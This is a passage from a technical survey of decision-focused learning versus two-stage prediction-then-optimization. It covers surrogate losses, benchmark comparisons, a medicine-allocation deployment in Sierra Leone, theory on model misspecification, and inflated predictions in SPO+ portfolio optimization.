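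If the price is 2 per kilogram, a 3-kilogram item with a predicted value of 7 has an adjusted score of 7 − 6 = 1, and a 5-kilogram item with a predicted value of 9 has a score of −1. Leaving an item scores 0. The method uses a softmax to turn these scores into probabilities. At a temperature of 1, the first item has a 73% chance of being taken and the second has a 27% chance. The basic loss is the negative of the true value of this soft decision, averaged over the groups. This loss is easy to differentiate, and the solver runs only when the program updates the prices.

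Rodriguez-Diaz and colleagues proved that regret goes to zero as this loss approaches its minimum and the temperature falls, if the prices are up to date and the best option in each group is clearly better than the others. The proof also requires that the relaxed problem, which allows fractional choices, always has a whole-number solution. This is typically true for shortest paths and simple assignment problems. Knapsack problems usually don't meet this condition, which adds an error term.

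They tested the method on matching 10 or 50 people to three locations and on knapsacks with 24 or 48 items. It reached low regret much sooner than SPO+ or quadratic smoothing in all four settings. In the two larger settings, quadratic smoothing eventually reached slightly lower regret but took around 100 times as long. Computing the prices once, before training, also gave low regret quickly.

These results show a large advantage over methods that solve at every step. Rodriguez-Diaz and colleagues didn't test cached methods or LODLs, which also avoid most solver calls. The loss they used in practice also subtracts the prices from the true values and includes a squared-error term, so the prices may not account for all the improvement.

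### A loss surface that is both flat and sharp

Using fewer solver calls makes training faster, but the gradients can still be unstable. In the two-route example, interpolation with λ = 0.1 gives a nonzero gradient only when the model wrongly favors the second route by less than 0.1. Within that band, the loss has a slope of 10 with respect to the predicted gap. A model can go many steps without a correction and then receive one large enough to overshoot.

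Jeon and colleagues measured this effect on problems with differentiable solvers. In a portfolio problem, the decision loss had almost no curvature in most directions. When the task was to divide an advertising budget among websites, the prediction loss typically had a gradient 10 to 1,000 times the length of the decision loss's gradient, and the two gradients often pointed in conflicting directions.

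Adding the gradients can therefore make decisions worse. Suppose the prediction gradient is 100 times as long as the decision gradient and the angle between them is 120 degrees. Their sum is 119.5 degrees from the decision gradient, so a small step that follows it increases the decision loss. Jeon and colleagues first scale both gradients to length 1, giving u_pred and u_dec, and then use the direction of

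αu_pred + u_dec.

With α = 1, this direction is 60 degrees from each gradient, so a small enough step reduces both losses. The gradient used for the step has a length equal to the geometric mean of the two original lengths. In one version α stays at 1, and in the other it follows 1/(1 + e^(t − 50)), where t is the number of passes through the data. With this schedule, the prediction gradient has nearly full weight until pass 45 and less than 1% by pass 55.

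The table shows average regret over ten runs, scaled so that 0 is the best possible decision and 1 is a poor reference decision. The third row uses the best of five fixed weights for each problem.

| Training method | Weighted knapsack | Advertising budget with 500 fake targets | Portfolio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction loss only | 0.360 | 0.577 | 0.515 |
| Decision loss only | 0.330 | 0.387 | 0.517 |
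| Fixed mix of the two losses | 0.219 | 0.338 | 0.509 |
| Guided, α stays at 1 | 0.201 | 0.278 | 0.504 |
| Guided, α falls during training | 0.204 | 0.288 | 0.504 |

Most of the improvement on the knapsack comes from using both losses, since even a fixed mix cuts regret by about a third compared with the decision loss alone. The further gain from guidance is small compared with the reported uncertainty of about 0.13. On an unweighted knapsack, the best fixed mix had slightly lower regret than guidance (0.063 versus 0.066).

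Jeon and colleagues argue that accurate predictions matter most early in training, when a model's outputs are poor. But keeping the prediction gradient at full weight throughout did about as well as phasing it out. They proved that, with α fixed at 1, training converges to a point where no small step can improve both losses to first order. The decision loss may still be above its minimum at this point, because reducing it further could require less accurate predictions.

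## Does decision-focused training give better decisions in tests and in use?

Most results so far come from researchers testing their own methods, usually on a few problems. Other groups have since compared many methods on the same problems, and one team has tried decision-focused training on a country's medicine supply. Many of the tests build on a simulation from the paper that introduced SPO+.

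### Routes through a five-by-five grid

Elmachtoub and Grigas simulated a driver who crosses a five-by-five grid of junctions from the northwest corner to the southeast, moving only south or east. The grid has 40 road segments, and the model predicts the cost of each one from five features. The true cost of a segment is

[(s + 3)^deg + 1] × noise,

where s is a score that adds up a random selection of the features and rescales the sum. The noise is either absent or a random multiplier between 0.5 and 1.5.

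The whole number deg sets how badly a linear model fits. When deg is 1, the average cost is linear in the features. Before noise, a segment with a fairly high score of 0.7 costs 4.7, and one with a fairly low score of −0.7 costs 3.3. When deg is 8, the same two segments cost about 35,000 and 780. Least squares then mainly reduces errors on the most expensive segments, which a good route usually avoids.

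Elmachtoub and Grigas trained linear models on SPO+, squared error and absolute error. They also trained random forests to predict each cost accurately. Random forests average many decision trees and can learn curved relationships. They used 100, 1,000 or 5,000 training examples and ran each setting 50 times, with a new random rule for the costs each time. They tested every model on 10,000 new examples.

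When deg was 1 or 2, the three linear models did about equally well, with least squares slightly ahead when costs were noisy. As deg rose, SPO+ generally did best. But with 5,000 examples, the random forests did about as well as SPO+, even though their training didn't use the route problem. With 100 examples, the forests were almost always worst.

Part of the gap between SPO+ and least squares at high degrees comes from extreme costs. With 1,000 examples and a degree of 6 or 8, training on absolute error, which is less sensitive to outliers, also beat least squares, though it did not match SPO+. The forests might have done better with tuning, since Elmachtoub and Grigas tuned the linear models' regularization in the smaller samples but left the forests at standard settings. A second simulation, on choosing a portfolio of 50 assets under a risk limit, showed a similar pattern, but SPO+ pulled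 ahead only at a higher degree of nonlinearity.

### Eleven methods on seven problems

Mandi, Kotary and colleagues repeated both simulations and added five more problems. They compared two-stage training with ten decision-focused methods, running each method ten times from different starting weights. The table covers six of the seven problems. The seventh, subset selection, had only the correct choices as labels, so they left out methods that need the true values, including two-stage training.

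| Problem | Predictor | How two-stage training did | Strongest decision-focused methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid routes | Linear | Best at degree 1, level with SPO+ at degree 2, behind most methods at degree 8 | SPO+, Fenchel-Young, implicit maximum likelihood |
| Portfolio with a risk limit | Linear | Very well, slightly behind SPO+ except at degree 1 | SPO+, contrastive and pairwise ranking losses |
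| Routes on game maps | Image network | Far behind every other method | Listwise ranking, SPO+, contrastive loss |
| Job scheduling | Linear | Ahead of the listwise and pairwise ranking losses | SPO+, contrastive loss, Fenchel-Young, implicit maximum likelihood |
| Knapsack | Linear | Behind SPO+, interpolation and smoothing | Quadratic smoothing at low capacity, interpolation at higher capacity |
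| Matching papers by citation | Neural network | Close to most methods in two of three versions | Quadratic smoothing, implicit maximum likelihood |

SPO+ was the most reliable method, although others often beat it on individual problems. The contrastive loss usually came close. Interpolation, implicit maximum likelihood, Fenchel-Young and quadratic smoothing all did worse than two-stage training on the portfolio problem, where the risk limit gives the feasible set a curved boundary. Quadratic smoothing did well on matching but poorly on scheduling, which Mandi and colleagues suggest is because allowing fractional choices changes the best schedule too much.

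The game maps give the clearest evidence for decision-focused training, whose advantage grew with map size. Larger maps have more cells, so the same level of prediction error is more likely to change part of the route. By contrast, every method's regret on citation matching was above 80% of the best possible value, so even the best methods made poor matches.

On the scheduling problem, one pass through the training data took almost 100 times as long with SPO+, interpolation, implicit maximum likelihood or Fenchel-Young as with two-stage training. The contrastive and ranking losses took much less time because they used cached decisions and called the solver on only 5% of steps. The contrastive loss is therefore attractive for large problems, where it might give most of the benefit of SPO+ with much less training time.

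Mandi and colleagues reported regret in box plots, which show the order of the methods more clearly than the size of the gaps between them. They also chose linear predictors for several problems to test how the methods perform when predictions are inaccurate. Those problems therefore favor decision-focused training.

### Seven wins out of eight

In *There is No Silver Bullet*, Geng, Ruan and colleagues (2023) compared two-stage training with ten decision-focused methods on eight problems. On most of them, the predictor was a small neural network with two layers of 32 units, which can fit curves that a linear model can't. They concluded that decision-focused training was better on seven problems, but that no single method was best on all eight.

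The table gives regret as a percentage of the best possible value, except for the portfolio, where it is an absolute amount. The last column shows how many of the decision-focused methods that ran had lower regret than two-stage training.

| Problem | Two-stage | SPO+ | Listwise ranking | Best decision-focused result | Methods that beat two-stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knapsack, simulated | 6.60 | 6.22 | 6.03 | 6.03 | 4 of 10 |
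| Knapsack, electricity prices | 8.75 | 8.41 | 8.08 | 8.08 | 4 of 10 |
| Job scheduling | 1.79 | 1.51 | 1.55 | 1.51 | 5 of 9 |
| Choosing websites for a campaign | 20.3 | 5.56 | 5.74 | 5.56 | 5 of 9 |
| Picking the top 5 of 50 items | 0.11 | 160 | 0.19 | 0.17 | 0 of 9 |
| Matching papers by citation | 93.0 | 93.3 | 91.8 | 91.0 | 9 of 10 |
| Portfolio | 0.243 | 0.245 | 0.249 | 0.160 | 2 of 10 |

The score of seven out of eight compares the best of up to ten decision-focused methods with a single baseline, two-stage training. If all the methods were equally good and their results differed only by luck, the best of ten decision-focused methods would still beat two-stage training about ten times in eleven. Over the whole benchmark, luck alone would give the decision-focused methods about seven wins out of eight.

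Decision-focused training looks less effective when each method is considered separately. Only 29 of the 67 decision-focused results in the table beat two-stage training. Nine of those 29 are on citation matching, where every method lost over 90% of the possible value and the test set had only six graphs. Listwise ranking beat two-stage training on five of the seven problems, and SPO+ and the learned loss (LODL) each beat it on four.

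Some of the gains still seem unlikely to be due to luck. Geng and colleagues ran the simulated knapsack in seven versions, with different capacities and between 20 and 100 items. SPO+ beat two-stage training in all seven, though only by 0.2 to 0.4 percentage points. Listwise ranking and the learned loss both did worse than two-stage training when there were 40 or more items. SPO+ also cut regret by almost three quarters in the task of choosing websites.

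The task of picking the top 5 of 50 items has the opposite problem. An item with feature x is worth 10x³ − 6.5x, and Geng and colleagues drew x uniformly between 0 and 1. The best items are then nearly always those with the largest x, and even a straight line fitted by least squares would slope upward and pick them. SPO+ had a regret of 160%, so the items it picked had a negative total value. A second method had the same regret to three decimal places. These results look more like a failure in training than a fair measure of the two losses.

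The eighth problem uses records of 269,329 users from a financial technology platform that advertises loans. For each user, the program chooses a combination of channels, such as text messages and phone calls, within a total budget. The measure is uplift, an estimate of the extra conversions from these choices.

| Method | Uplift |
|---|---|
| Two-stage | 0.069 |
| Direct decision-focused training | 0.088 |
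| Interpolation | 0.134 |
| Identity method | 0.135 |

Geng and colleagues found that uplift nearly doubled on real industrial data, but their test period was only six weeks, and they estimated uplift from past records without running new campaigns. They did not test SPO+ or the ranking losses, the methods that looked strongest elsewhere, because these needed labels or sample solutions that the records didn't contain.

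Training time depended mostly on how hard the optimization problem was. A pass through the data with SPO+ took about 12 times as long as with two-stage training on the simulated knapsack, and about 270 times as long on scheduling. The learned loss took only about 1.4 times as long as two-stage training on scheduling, but that figure excludes generating its 5,000 samples.

Geng and colleagues also tried a low-compute compromise, training on accuracy for 150 passes and then on decisions for another 150. Compared with training on decisions throughout, this improved the interpolation method on four of the table's seven problems and the identity method on five. In some cases, it also beat two-stage training.

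### Why the rankings are unstable

Both benchmarks include a knapsack problem built from the same Irish electricity prices, but their rankings of the methods are nearly opposite. In the tests by Mandi and colleagues, interpolation had the lowest regret in two of three versions, and the ranking losses did poorly. In Geng and colleagues' version, listwise ranking was best, and interpolation had a regret of 35.7%, about four times that of two-stage training. The two benchmarks used different predictors and problem details, and Mandi and colleagues tuned interpolation separately for each version. A practitioner who picked a method from either table could easily pick the wrong one.

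Tuning also differed between methods within the same benchmark. Mandi and colleagues tried the same eight learning rates for two-stage training and SPO+. Implicit maximum likelihood has three more settings, which gives 576 combinations. Trying more combinations gives a method more chances to do well, but it also takes more computation, which the training times leave out. Differences in tuning can't explain the good results of SPO+, because it had no more settings to tune than two-stage training.

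Both groups chose the two-stage baseline's settings by regret on validation data, which requires running the solver, and Geng and colleagues also used validation regret to decide when to stop training. A forecasting team that never ran the solver would probably do somewhat worse than this baseline. The results are therefore a fairly demanding test of whether it is worth using the solver during training when it is already available for choosing between finished models.

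Tests of decision-focused training generally give every method the same predictor within each problem. They therefore rarely show whether a company with poor decisions could do as well by collecting more data, adding features or using a more flexible model, while still training for accuracy. The original grid test is one of the few to include such a comparison, and its random forests caught up with SPO+ given enough data. Tests should also include simpler changes to the loss, such as the extra weight on costly examples that gave Donti and colleagues much of their gain in electricity scheduling.

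Nine of the fifteen problems in the two benchmarks draw on three sources: Elmachtoub and Grigas's way of simulating costs, the Irish electricity prices and one network of academic citations. Researchers also share code; Geng and colleagues, for example, built partly on PyEPO, a library by Tang and Khalil that provides several decision-focused methods through a common interface. Shared code makes results easier to reproduce, but because the tests are not fully independent, agreement between them is weaker evidence than agreement on new data would be.

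Researchers also usually measure regret against perfect hindsight, so their scores include regret that no model could avoid. This can hide real differences between methods. If the unavoidable regret is 20% and two training methods score 24% and 22%, the second looks only slightly better, although it has halved the avoidable regret from 4% to 2%. In simulations, researchers know the true average costs and could subtract the unavoidable regret.

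The studies also average regret differently. Elmachtoub and Grigas divided the total regret over all test cases by the total of the best possible costs. Mandi and colleagues usually divided each case's regret by that case's own best cost and averaged the results. When deg is 8, some cases cost many times more than others. These cases dominate the first measure, while the second gives every case equal weight. A method could therefore lead on one measure and trail on the other with the same predictions.

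### Allocating medicines in Sierra Leone

Field evidence is much rarer than benchmark results. Mandi and colleagues describe one delivery-routing project in which decision-focused training did no better than two-stage training. The project's researchers blamed this on having fewer than 200 training examples. A maternal health program in India has used decision-focused training for decisions that repeat over time. The best-documented case for a single round of decisions is the supply of essential medicines in Sierra Leone.

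Every three months, Sierra Leone's government divides limited stocks of medicines among more than a thousand health facilities. Chung, Rostami and colleagues (2022), in *Decision-Aware Learning for Optimizing Health Supply Chains*, pointed out that an error in predicted demand does little harm at a well-stocked clinic but can leave patients without treatment at one about to run out. If well-stocked and poorly stocked clinics follow different patterns, a simple model trained for accuracy will fit a compromise between the two patterns.

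Their method has three steps:

1. Train a random forest to predict demand accurately.
2. Solve the allocation problem once, and use the solution to calculate how much a small change in each predicted demand would change the amount of unmet demand.
3. Retrain the forest, using the sizes of these effects as weights on the examples.

The optimizer then treats each tree's prediction as one possible outcome and chooses the allocation with the lowest average shortfall. The weights need only one round of solving, so the method works with almost any predictive model and a large dataset. An existing method that builds the decision loss into the trees hadn't finished after two days on the same data. Another, which differentiates through the solver, completed only three passes in several hours and performed very poorly.

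Chung and colleagues tested the method on eight medicines and 1,040 facilities, holding back the last month of data. They compared it with the same type of forest trained on squared error and followed by the same optimizer, which isolates the effect of the training loss. Unmet demand was lower for all eight medicines. It averaged 13% instead of 18% at ten facilities that receive large allocations, and 11% instead of 17% at ten that receive small ones.

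They also compared their method with the government's Excel tool, which relied mainly on average demand over the previous three months. Across the eight medicines, unmet demand averaged 1.3% with the new method and 15% with the Excel tool. It's unclear why the new method's overall average is so far below its averages for both groups of ten facilities. Both comparisons cover only one test month, so they don't show how much the advantage varies over time.

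*Improving access to essential medicines via decision-aware machine learning*, by Chung, Abdulai and colleagues in *Nature*, reports the results of putting a later version of the system into use. The government introduced it in some districts before others, starting with a pilot in five. The researchers used synthetic difference-in-differences, which weights the untreated districts so that their combined past trend matches that of the treated ones. Any later difference between the two trends is the estimated effect of the system.

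*Data from* (2026), the study's public data record, reports an estimated 19% rise in consumption of the allocated products in treated districts. Penn Today's *Transforming Health Care Logistics With Low Cost AI* reports a 32% rise at facilities serving poorer and more remote populations. The government then extended the system nationwide. It covers more than 70 products and an estimated two million women and young children, and costs $30 a month in server fees.

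The 19% effect is large, and it was measured in a real health system against a comparison group. The outcome is the amount of medicine patients received, which Penn Today calls a proxy for access, so it doesn't directly show how much their health improved. Officials could also override the recommendations, so the 19% reflects their decisions as well as the software's recommendations. The country has only 16 districts, so a few unusual ones could affect the estimate.

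The field result also can't show how much decision-focused training contributed, because the new system differed from the Excel tool in several ways. Springer Nature Communities' *Behind the Paper* describes a model that shares data across facilities and products and uses population-based estimates where records are poor. Either change could have improved the allocations even with a forest trained on squared error. To separate the effects, some districts would have to use the full system with ordinary training while others used it with decision-focused training. So far, the one-month test on past data is the closest thing to that experiment.

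## When does integrated training beat estimating first?

Benchmarks and field trials have not settled when decision-focused training is worth using, but some of the conditions are known from theory. The most important is how closely the model can match the process that produced the data. Elmachtoub, Lam and colleagues (2023) worked out the effect of this match for decisions with smooth, nonlinear expected costs in *Estimate-Then-Optimize versus Integrated-Estimation-Optimization versus Sample Average Approximation*.

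They start with a set of past outcomes and a model, which is a family of probability distributions with adjustable parameters θ. For each θ there is a decision w(θ) that would have the lowest expected cost if that θ were correct. They compare three procedures:

- Estimate-then-optimize picks the θ that makes the past outcomes most likely and then uses w(θ). This is two-stage training with maximum likelihood.
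- Integrated estimation-optimization picks the θ whose decision w(θ) would have cost least on the past outcomes. This is decision-focused training on the decision loss itself, without a surrogate.
- Sample average approximation drops the model and picks whichever decision would have cost least on the past outcomes.

### When demand really is exponential

The newsvendor from the earlier example buys each unit for 1, sells it for 4 and models demand as exponential with an unknown mean θ. The best order is the 75th percentile of demand, which under this model is θ ln 4, or about 1.386θ.

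With two-stage training, the seller orders 1.386 times the average past demand. With decision-focused training, the seller looks for the θ whose order would have earned the most on past demand. Every possible order corresponds to some θ, so this is the same as choosing the most profitable order for that data, which is the 75th percentile of past demand. Sample average approximation gives the same answer.

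If demand is exponential, both orders approach the right one as data accumulate, but their random errors differ. The sample mean has variance θ²/n, so the two-stage order has variance (ln 4)²θ²/n, or about 1.92θ²/n. The variance of a sample percentile is approximately q(1 − q)/(nf²), where q is the percentile and f is the density of demand at that point. Here q is 0.75 and f is 0.25/θ, so the variance is about 3θ²/n.

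The profit curve is flat at its peak, so a small error in the order reduces profit by about half the curvature times the error squared. With a curvature of 1/θ, the expected regret is about 0.96θ/n for two-stage training and 1.5θ/n for decision-focused training. Decision-focused training needs 56% more data to do equally well, because a percentile depends on how many observations fall on each side of it, not how far away they are. The adjusted multiplier from operational statistics improves on the two-stage order, but the gain shrinks faster than 1/n.

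The difference in profit is small. With 100 observations and a mean of 1, the seller loses about 0.010 or 0.015 from a best possible profit of 1.614.

Decision-focused training differs from sample average approximation when, for example, the seller has five products with independent demands and knows that the demands have the same mean. Estimating first and decision-focused training can both pool the data from all five products to estimate that mean, but sample average approximation sets each product's order from that product's own sales.

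| Procedure | Regret with one product, in units of θ/n | Total regret with five products, in units of θ/n |
|---|---|---|
| Two-stage training | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Decision-focused training | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Sample average approximation | 1.5 | 7.5 |

Elmachtoub and colleagues proved that this order holds in general when the model family contains the true distribution. For large samples, two-stage training is the least likely to produce regret above any given threshold, and sample average approximation is the most likely, though ties are possible. This property, called first-order stochastic dominance, is stronger than a lower average regret.

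The theorem assumes that the best decision and the best parameters are unique, that the expected cost curves upward around them, and that w(θ) changes smoothly. The basic form of the theorem also requires that the model have no more parameters than there are decision variables.

The proof uses the same reasoning as the example. Near the best decision, regret is roughly quadratic in the error, and with enough data the errors are approximately normal, so the methods' regrets can be compared through the covariance matrices of their errors. Maximum likelihood has the smallest possible covariance in large samples, by the Cramér–Rao bound, so two-stage training ranks first. Decision-focused training ranks second because its decisions can vary only in the directions the model allows, while sample average approximation also picks up noise in every other direction.

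The result extends to constrained problems and to decisions based on features. The version with features leaves out sample average approximation, which could memorize a separate decision for every training example.

### When demand is uniform

Now suppose demand is spread evenly between 0 and 2, but the seller still uses the exponential model. Mean demand is 1, so the two-stage order approaches 1.386, although the right order is 1.5. More data can't correct this. Decision-focused training converges to a mean of 1.082, which is a worse estimate of average demand but brings the order to 1.5.

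For this demand, the regret from ordering w is (w − 1.5)². The expected regret is about 0.0129 + 0.64/n with two-stage training and about 0.75/n with decision-focused training.

| Past observations | Two-stage regret | Decision-focused regret |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.077 | 0.075 |
| 100 | 0.019 | 0.0075 |
| 1,000 | 0.014 | 0.00075 |
| Unlimited | 0.0129 | 0 |

The two procedures perform about equally well with ten observations, and decision-focused training does better with more. But even with unlimited data, two-stage training loses only 0.6% of the best possible profit of 2.25, although a uniform distribution has a very different shape from an exponential one.

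Elmachtoub and colleagues proved that misspecification also reverses the general order. With unlimited data, sample average approximation has no regret, because it isn't limited to decisions the model can produce. Decision-focused training then has no more regret than two-stage training, because it finds the best decision that any θ can produce, including the maximum-likelihood θ.

### How much misspecification it takes

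Taken literally, these theorems imply that the ranking reverses as soon as the model is even slightly wrong, as practically every model is. Elmachtoub, Lam and colleagues (2025) therefore derived a comparison that changes gradually with the amount of misspecification, in *Dissecting the Impact of Model Misspecification in Data-Driven Optimization*. They split regret into a constant part that no amount of data removes, a random part that shrinks like 1/√n, and a part that shrinks like 1/n, where n is the sample size. Decision-focused training is never worse than estimating first on the first two parts, which they call a "double benefit".

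The uniform example shows both benefits. The two-stage order settles at 1.386, where the profit curve is still sloping, so random variation in the order moves regret up and down. With 100 observations, regret averages 0.019 and typically varies by about 0.018 from sample to sample. The decision-focused order settles at the peak of the curve, where a small error reduces profit very little. Two-stage training has the advantage on the 1/n part of regret when the model is nearly right, and even in this example (0.64 against 0.75), but the constant part soon outweighs it.

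In *The Bias-Variance Tradeoff in Data-Driven Optimization*, Lan, Liao and colleagues (2025) studied model errors about as large as the random error from a sample of size n, which is around 1/√n. In their analysis, the true distribution moves closer to the model as n grows. They use this as a mathematical device for comparing the two kinds of error and don't suggest that real data behave this way.

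| Size of the model error | Lowest bias | Lowest variance | Lowest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Much smaller than 1/√n | Negligible for all three | Two-stage | Two-stage |
| About 1/√n | Sample average approximation | Two-stage | Depends on the problem |
| Much larger than 1/√n | Sample average approximation | Negligible for all three | Sample average approximation |

Decision-focused training falls in the middle on every measure where the three procedures differ. In newsvendor simulations of the balanced case, it had the lowest regret of the three. The theory allows that outcome but doesn't guarantee it, and the simulations covered only two kinds of model error.

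Suppose the seller with one product faces roughly exponential demand with mean 1, but the model error shifts the two-stage order by b. That shift adds about b²/2 to the loss, while the lower variance of two-stage training reduces it by (3 − 1.92)/(2n), or 0.54/n. Two-stage training therefore wins when b is below about 1.04/√n, so the same model can be accurate enough for a small dataset but not for a large one. With 100 observations, two-stage training still wins if its order is up to 7.5% off, but with 10,000 the limit is 0.75%.

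Some model errors do no harm. The two-stage seller still makes the right decision if the true 75th percentile equals 1.386 times the true mean, as it does for many distributions that aren't exponential. Lan and colleagues found a more general class of nearly harmless errors, which resemble a change in the model's parameters. In their example, the model is a normal distribution with variance 1 and unknown mean, and the true density is a standard normal curve multiplied by 1 + tz and rescaled, with negative values set to zero. For small t, this density is almost the same as a normal curve shifted by t. The maximum likelihood estimate of the mean includes that shift, and the remaining error is proportional to t².

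### Linear costs and near ties

In these smooth problems, when the model is correctly specified, regret falls at a rate of 1/n under all three procedures, and only the constant differs. Hu and colleagues found that the rates can also differ in contextual linear optimization, where the decision jumps between corners of the feasible region.

The rates depend on how often two decisions are nearly tied. In each context, let the gap be the difference in expected cost between the best corner and the next best. The margin condition requires that the chance of a gap between 0 and δ is at most a constant times δ^α, so a larger α means near ties are rarer. Every problem satisfies the condition with α = 0. Typically α is 1, for example when average costs are linear in features with a bounded density.

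| α | Two-stage regret | Decision-focused regret | Data needed to cut regret to a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/n^(1/2) | 1/n^(1/2) | 100 times as much for both |
| 1 | 1/n | 1/n^(2/3) | 10 times for two-stage, 32 for decision-focused |
| 2 | 1/n^(3/2) | 1/n^(3/4) | 4.6 times for two-stage, 22 for decision-focused |

These rates omit logarithmic factors. The general exponents are (1 + α)/2 for two-stage training and (1 + α)/(2 + α) for decision-focused training.

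The two-stage rate follows from the earlier point that small prediction errors rarely cause wrong decisions, and that the wrong decisions they do cause add little regret. When prediction errors are about 1/√n, a wrong decision has a probability of about 1/n^(α/2) and adds about 1/√n of regret. Multiplying the two gives the rate in the table.

Regret shrinks more slowly under decision-focused training because it uses less of the data. In the example where the true cost per unit is x, spread evenly from −1 to 1, and the model predicts x − θ, two-stage training estimates θ by averaging the errors of all n observations. Decision-focused training can use only the observations between 0 and θ, about nθ/2 of them, to distinguish a cutoff of θ from the correct cutoff of 0. The difference in their total cost is around nθ², and the noise in that difference is around √(nθ). The difference exceeds the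 noise only when θ is larger than about 1/n^(1/3), which leaves a regret of about 1/n^(2/3). In simulations with up to 2,048 observations, Hu and colleagues found that regret shrank as 1/n^1.02 for two-stage training and 1/n^0.669 for decision-focused training, close to the predicted 1/n and 1/n^(2/3).

They also proved that no method relying only on the best policy being in its class can improve on the decision-focused rate by more than logarithmic factors. Two-stage training does better because it also relies on the model for average costs being right. Its rate also requires that a low average prediction error imply a low error in almost every context.

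The theorems cover exact minimization of the decision loss, which is usually too hard to compute. Hu and colleagues therefore used SPO+ when they compared integrated with two-stage training on grid routes whose costs were a fifth-degree polynomial in the features. With the correct polynomial terms, two-stage training did better. With a plain linear model, SPO+ did better, though its regret was still sizable. With a flexible kernel model, two-stage training again beat SPO+ and did almost as well as it had with the correct terms. On the larger samples, they had to train the kernel version of SPO+ by an approximate method, which may explain some of its disadvantage there.

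### When unknown quantities multiply

Two-stage training can also fail when it predicts averages perfectly. *The Perils of Learning Before Optimizing* (2021) constructs a case where each option's cost is the product of two unknown quantities, such as the number of units needed and the price per unit.

Suppose an option's cost is the product of two quantities. For option A, the quantities are either 0 and 100 or 100 and 0, with equal chance. For option B, both are always 49. Each of A's quantities averages 50, so a planner who multiplies the averages expects A to cost 2,500 and B to cost 2,401, and chooses B. But one of A's quantities is always zero, so A never costs anything.

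The mean of a product equals the product of the means plus the covariance. For A, the covariance is −2,500, which exactly cancels the planner's estimate. If the 100 becomes a larger number N and the 49 becomes a number just under N/2, the planner still chooses B and loses almost N²/4. The loss therefore has no upper limit, while the cost of the best choice stays the same.

With decision-focused training, the model can learn to predict a low value for one of A's quantities, which is a poor forecast but leads to the right choice. A simpler remedy is to predict each product directly. The objective is linear in the products, so a model that does this can be trained with ordinary squared error and still choose correctly. A model of the joint distribution would work too. Correlation doesn't cause this problem in route choice, because travel times add up, and the mean of a sum is the sum of the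 means however the times are correlated.

### What a practitioner can check

The cost formula is the easiest thing to check. If the unknown quantities enter it linearly, predicting their means is enough. If they are multiplied together, the model should predict the products or the joint distribution. If the cost is nonlinear in some other way, the choice of distribution matters, and a wrong choice can cause a permanent loss.

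Training on progressively more data shows whether the model is the limiting factor. If held-out decision costs stop falling under two-stage training but keep falling under decision-focused training, misspecification is probably hurting the decisions. If costs level off under both, the model family may be too limited. Elmachtoub and colleagues saw this in simulations with five products when they gave the model the wrong standard deviations. If costs are still falling under both, random error still matters, which favors two-stage training if the model is close to right.

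Training a more flexible model for accuracy is also worth trying. If its decisions match those of the simpler decision-focused model, the solver may not need to be in the training loop. But a flexible model has more parameters to estimate, so a simple, slightly wrong model can still do better on a small dataset.

In routing and other linear problems, a practitioner can compare the predicted gap between the two best decisions with the typical error in predicting that gap. If the gap is usually much larger than the error, two-stage training will seldom lead to the wrong decision. The choice of training method matters more when near ties are common, although each mistake at a near tie makes the outcome only slightly worse.

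For the newsvendor, about 75% of held-out demand should fall below the order. When demand is uniform, the exponential model's order covers only 69%. That shortfall reaches twice its standard error only after about 230 held-out observations, but decision-focused training is already ahead after about ten observations. A model can therefore pass a reasonable test of fit and still be wrong enough that two-stage training does worse. It is safer to also compare the two methods' decision costs on held-out data.

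## What do predictions trained for one decision lose?

Good decisions on held-out data show that a model suits the decision it was trained for, but not how it would do on a different one. A decision-focused model can score perfectly even if its predictions are poor estimates of the true values, because every prediction in the right normal cone makes the same decision optimal and so scores equally well.

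Take the two routes with true costs (4, 5), and suppose that a third route opens with a known cost of 6.

| Prediction for the first two routes | Squared error | Loss with two routes | Choice with three routes | Loss with three routes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (8, 12) | 65 | 0 | third | 2 |
| (5, 4.5) | 1.25 | 1 | second | 1 |
| (4.4, 4.6) | 0.32 | 0 | first | 0 |

The prediction (8, 12) works until the third route opens. The driver then compares the first route's predicted cost of 8, which is too high, with the third route's true cost of 6. The driver wrongly takes the third route and loses more than with the prediction (5, 4.5). When both costs came from the model, doubling them or adding 10 to each didn't change the driver's choice, much as reward shaping can alter a reward function without altering the best policy. The scale and offset of the predictions matter once even one cost comes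 from outside the model, and a fee or a deadline can also make them matter.

### Lost scale and lost distinctions

Some of this damage is easy to repair. In the example with four traffic grades, the line 7 + 2x always leads the driver to the better choice when the fixed route takes 10 minutes. But it predicts 13 minutes for the second route in grade 3, where the average is 28. If roadworks raise the fixed route to 20 minutes, the driver takes the second route in grade 3 and loses 8 minutes. Because the line still gives each grade a different prediction, an analyst can recover all four averages by replacing each prediction with the average time observed when the model made it.

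Now suppose a model predicts 9 minutes in grades 0 and 1, and 13 in grades 2 and 3. It also chooses perfectly against the 10-minute route. If the grades are equally common, the same repair raises the 13 to 19.5, the average of the true times of 11 and 28. The driver still takes the second route in grade 3 and loses 8 minutes. Because grades 2 and 3 share a prediction, no adjustment to it can separate them, and the model didn't need to separate them for the original decision.

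Liu gives an inventory example with three types of customer whose demand distributions have different shapes but the same 70th percentile, 10 units. A seller whose costs make the 70th percentile the best order quantity can treat them as one group. If the price rises and the best quantity becomes the 90th percentile, the three types may need different orders, which can't be worked out from a forecast for the whole group.

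### Portfolios built on inflated returns

*Decision-Induced Ranking Explains Prediction Inflation and Excessive Turnover in SPO-Based Portfolio Optimization* (Wang and Hasuike, 2026) simulated monthly investing from 2020 to 2026 with three sets of assets: the companies in the Dow Jones index, eight broad exchange-traded funds, and ten funds that mostly follow particular sectors or styles. A linear model predicted returns from recent prices and trading volumes, and an optimizer weighed the predicted returns against risk and a trading fee of 0.5%.

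With SPO+ training, the predicted returns varied far more than either actual returns or the predictions of the same model trained on squared error. Wang and Hasuike regard the SPO+ predictions as scores for choosing assets rather than forecasts. They also cite a 2025 study by Lee and co-authors, in which decision-focused portfolios often held the fewest assets the constraints allowed.

Inflated predictions matter here because the fee doesn't grow with them. Moving all the money from one asset to another incurs the fee on both the sale and the purchase, 1% in total. If the second asset's expected return is only 0.5 percentage points higher, the investor should not switch. A model that inflates the gap tenfold predicts a 5-point difference, which makes the switch look worthwhile.

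The table shows how much of the portfolio each method traded per month, at one of the five levels of risk aversion tested.

| Method | Dow companies | Broad funds | Sector and style funds |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPO+ | 95.8% | 87.1% | 90.0% |
| SPO+, predictions cut off at ±10% | 57.0% | 59.0% | 55.5% |
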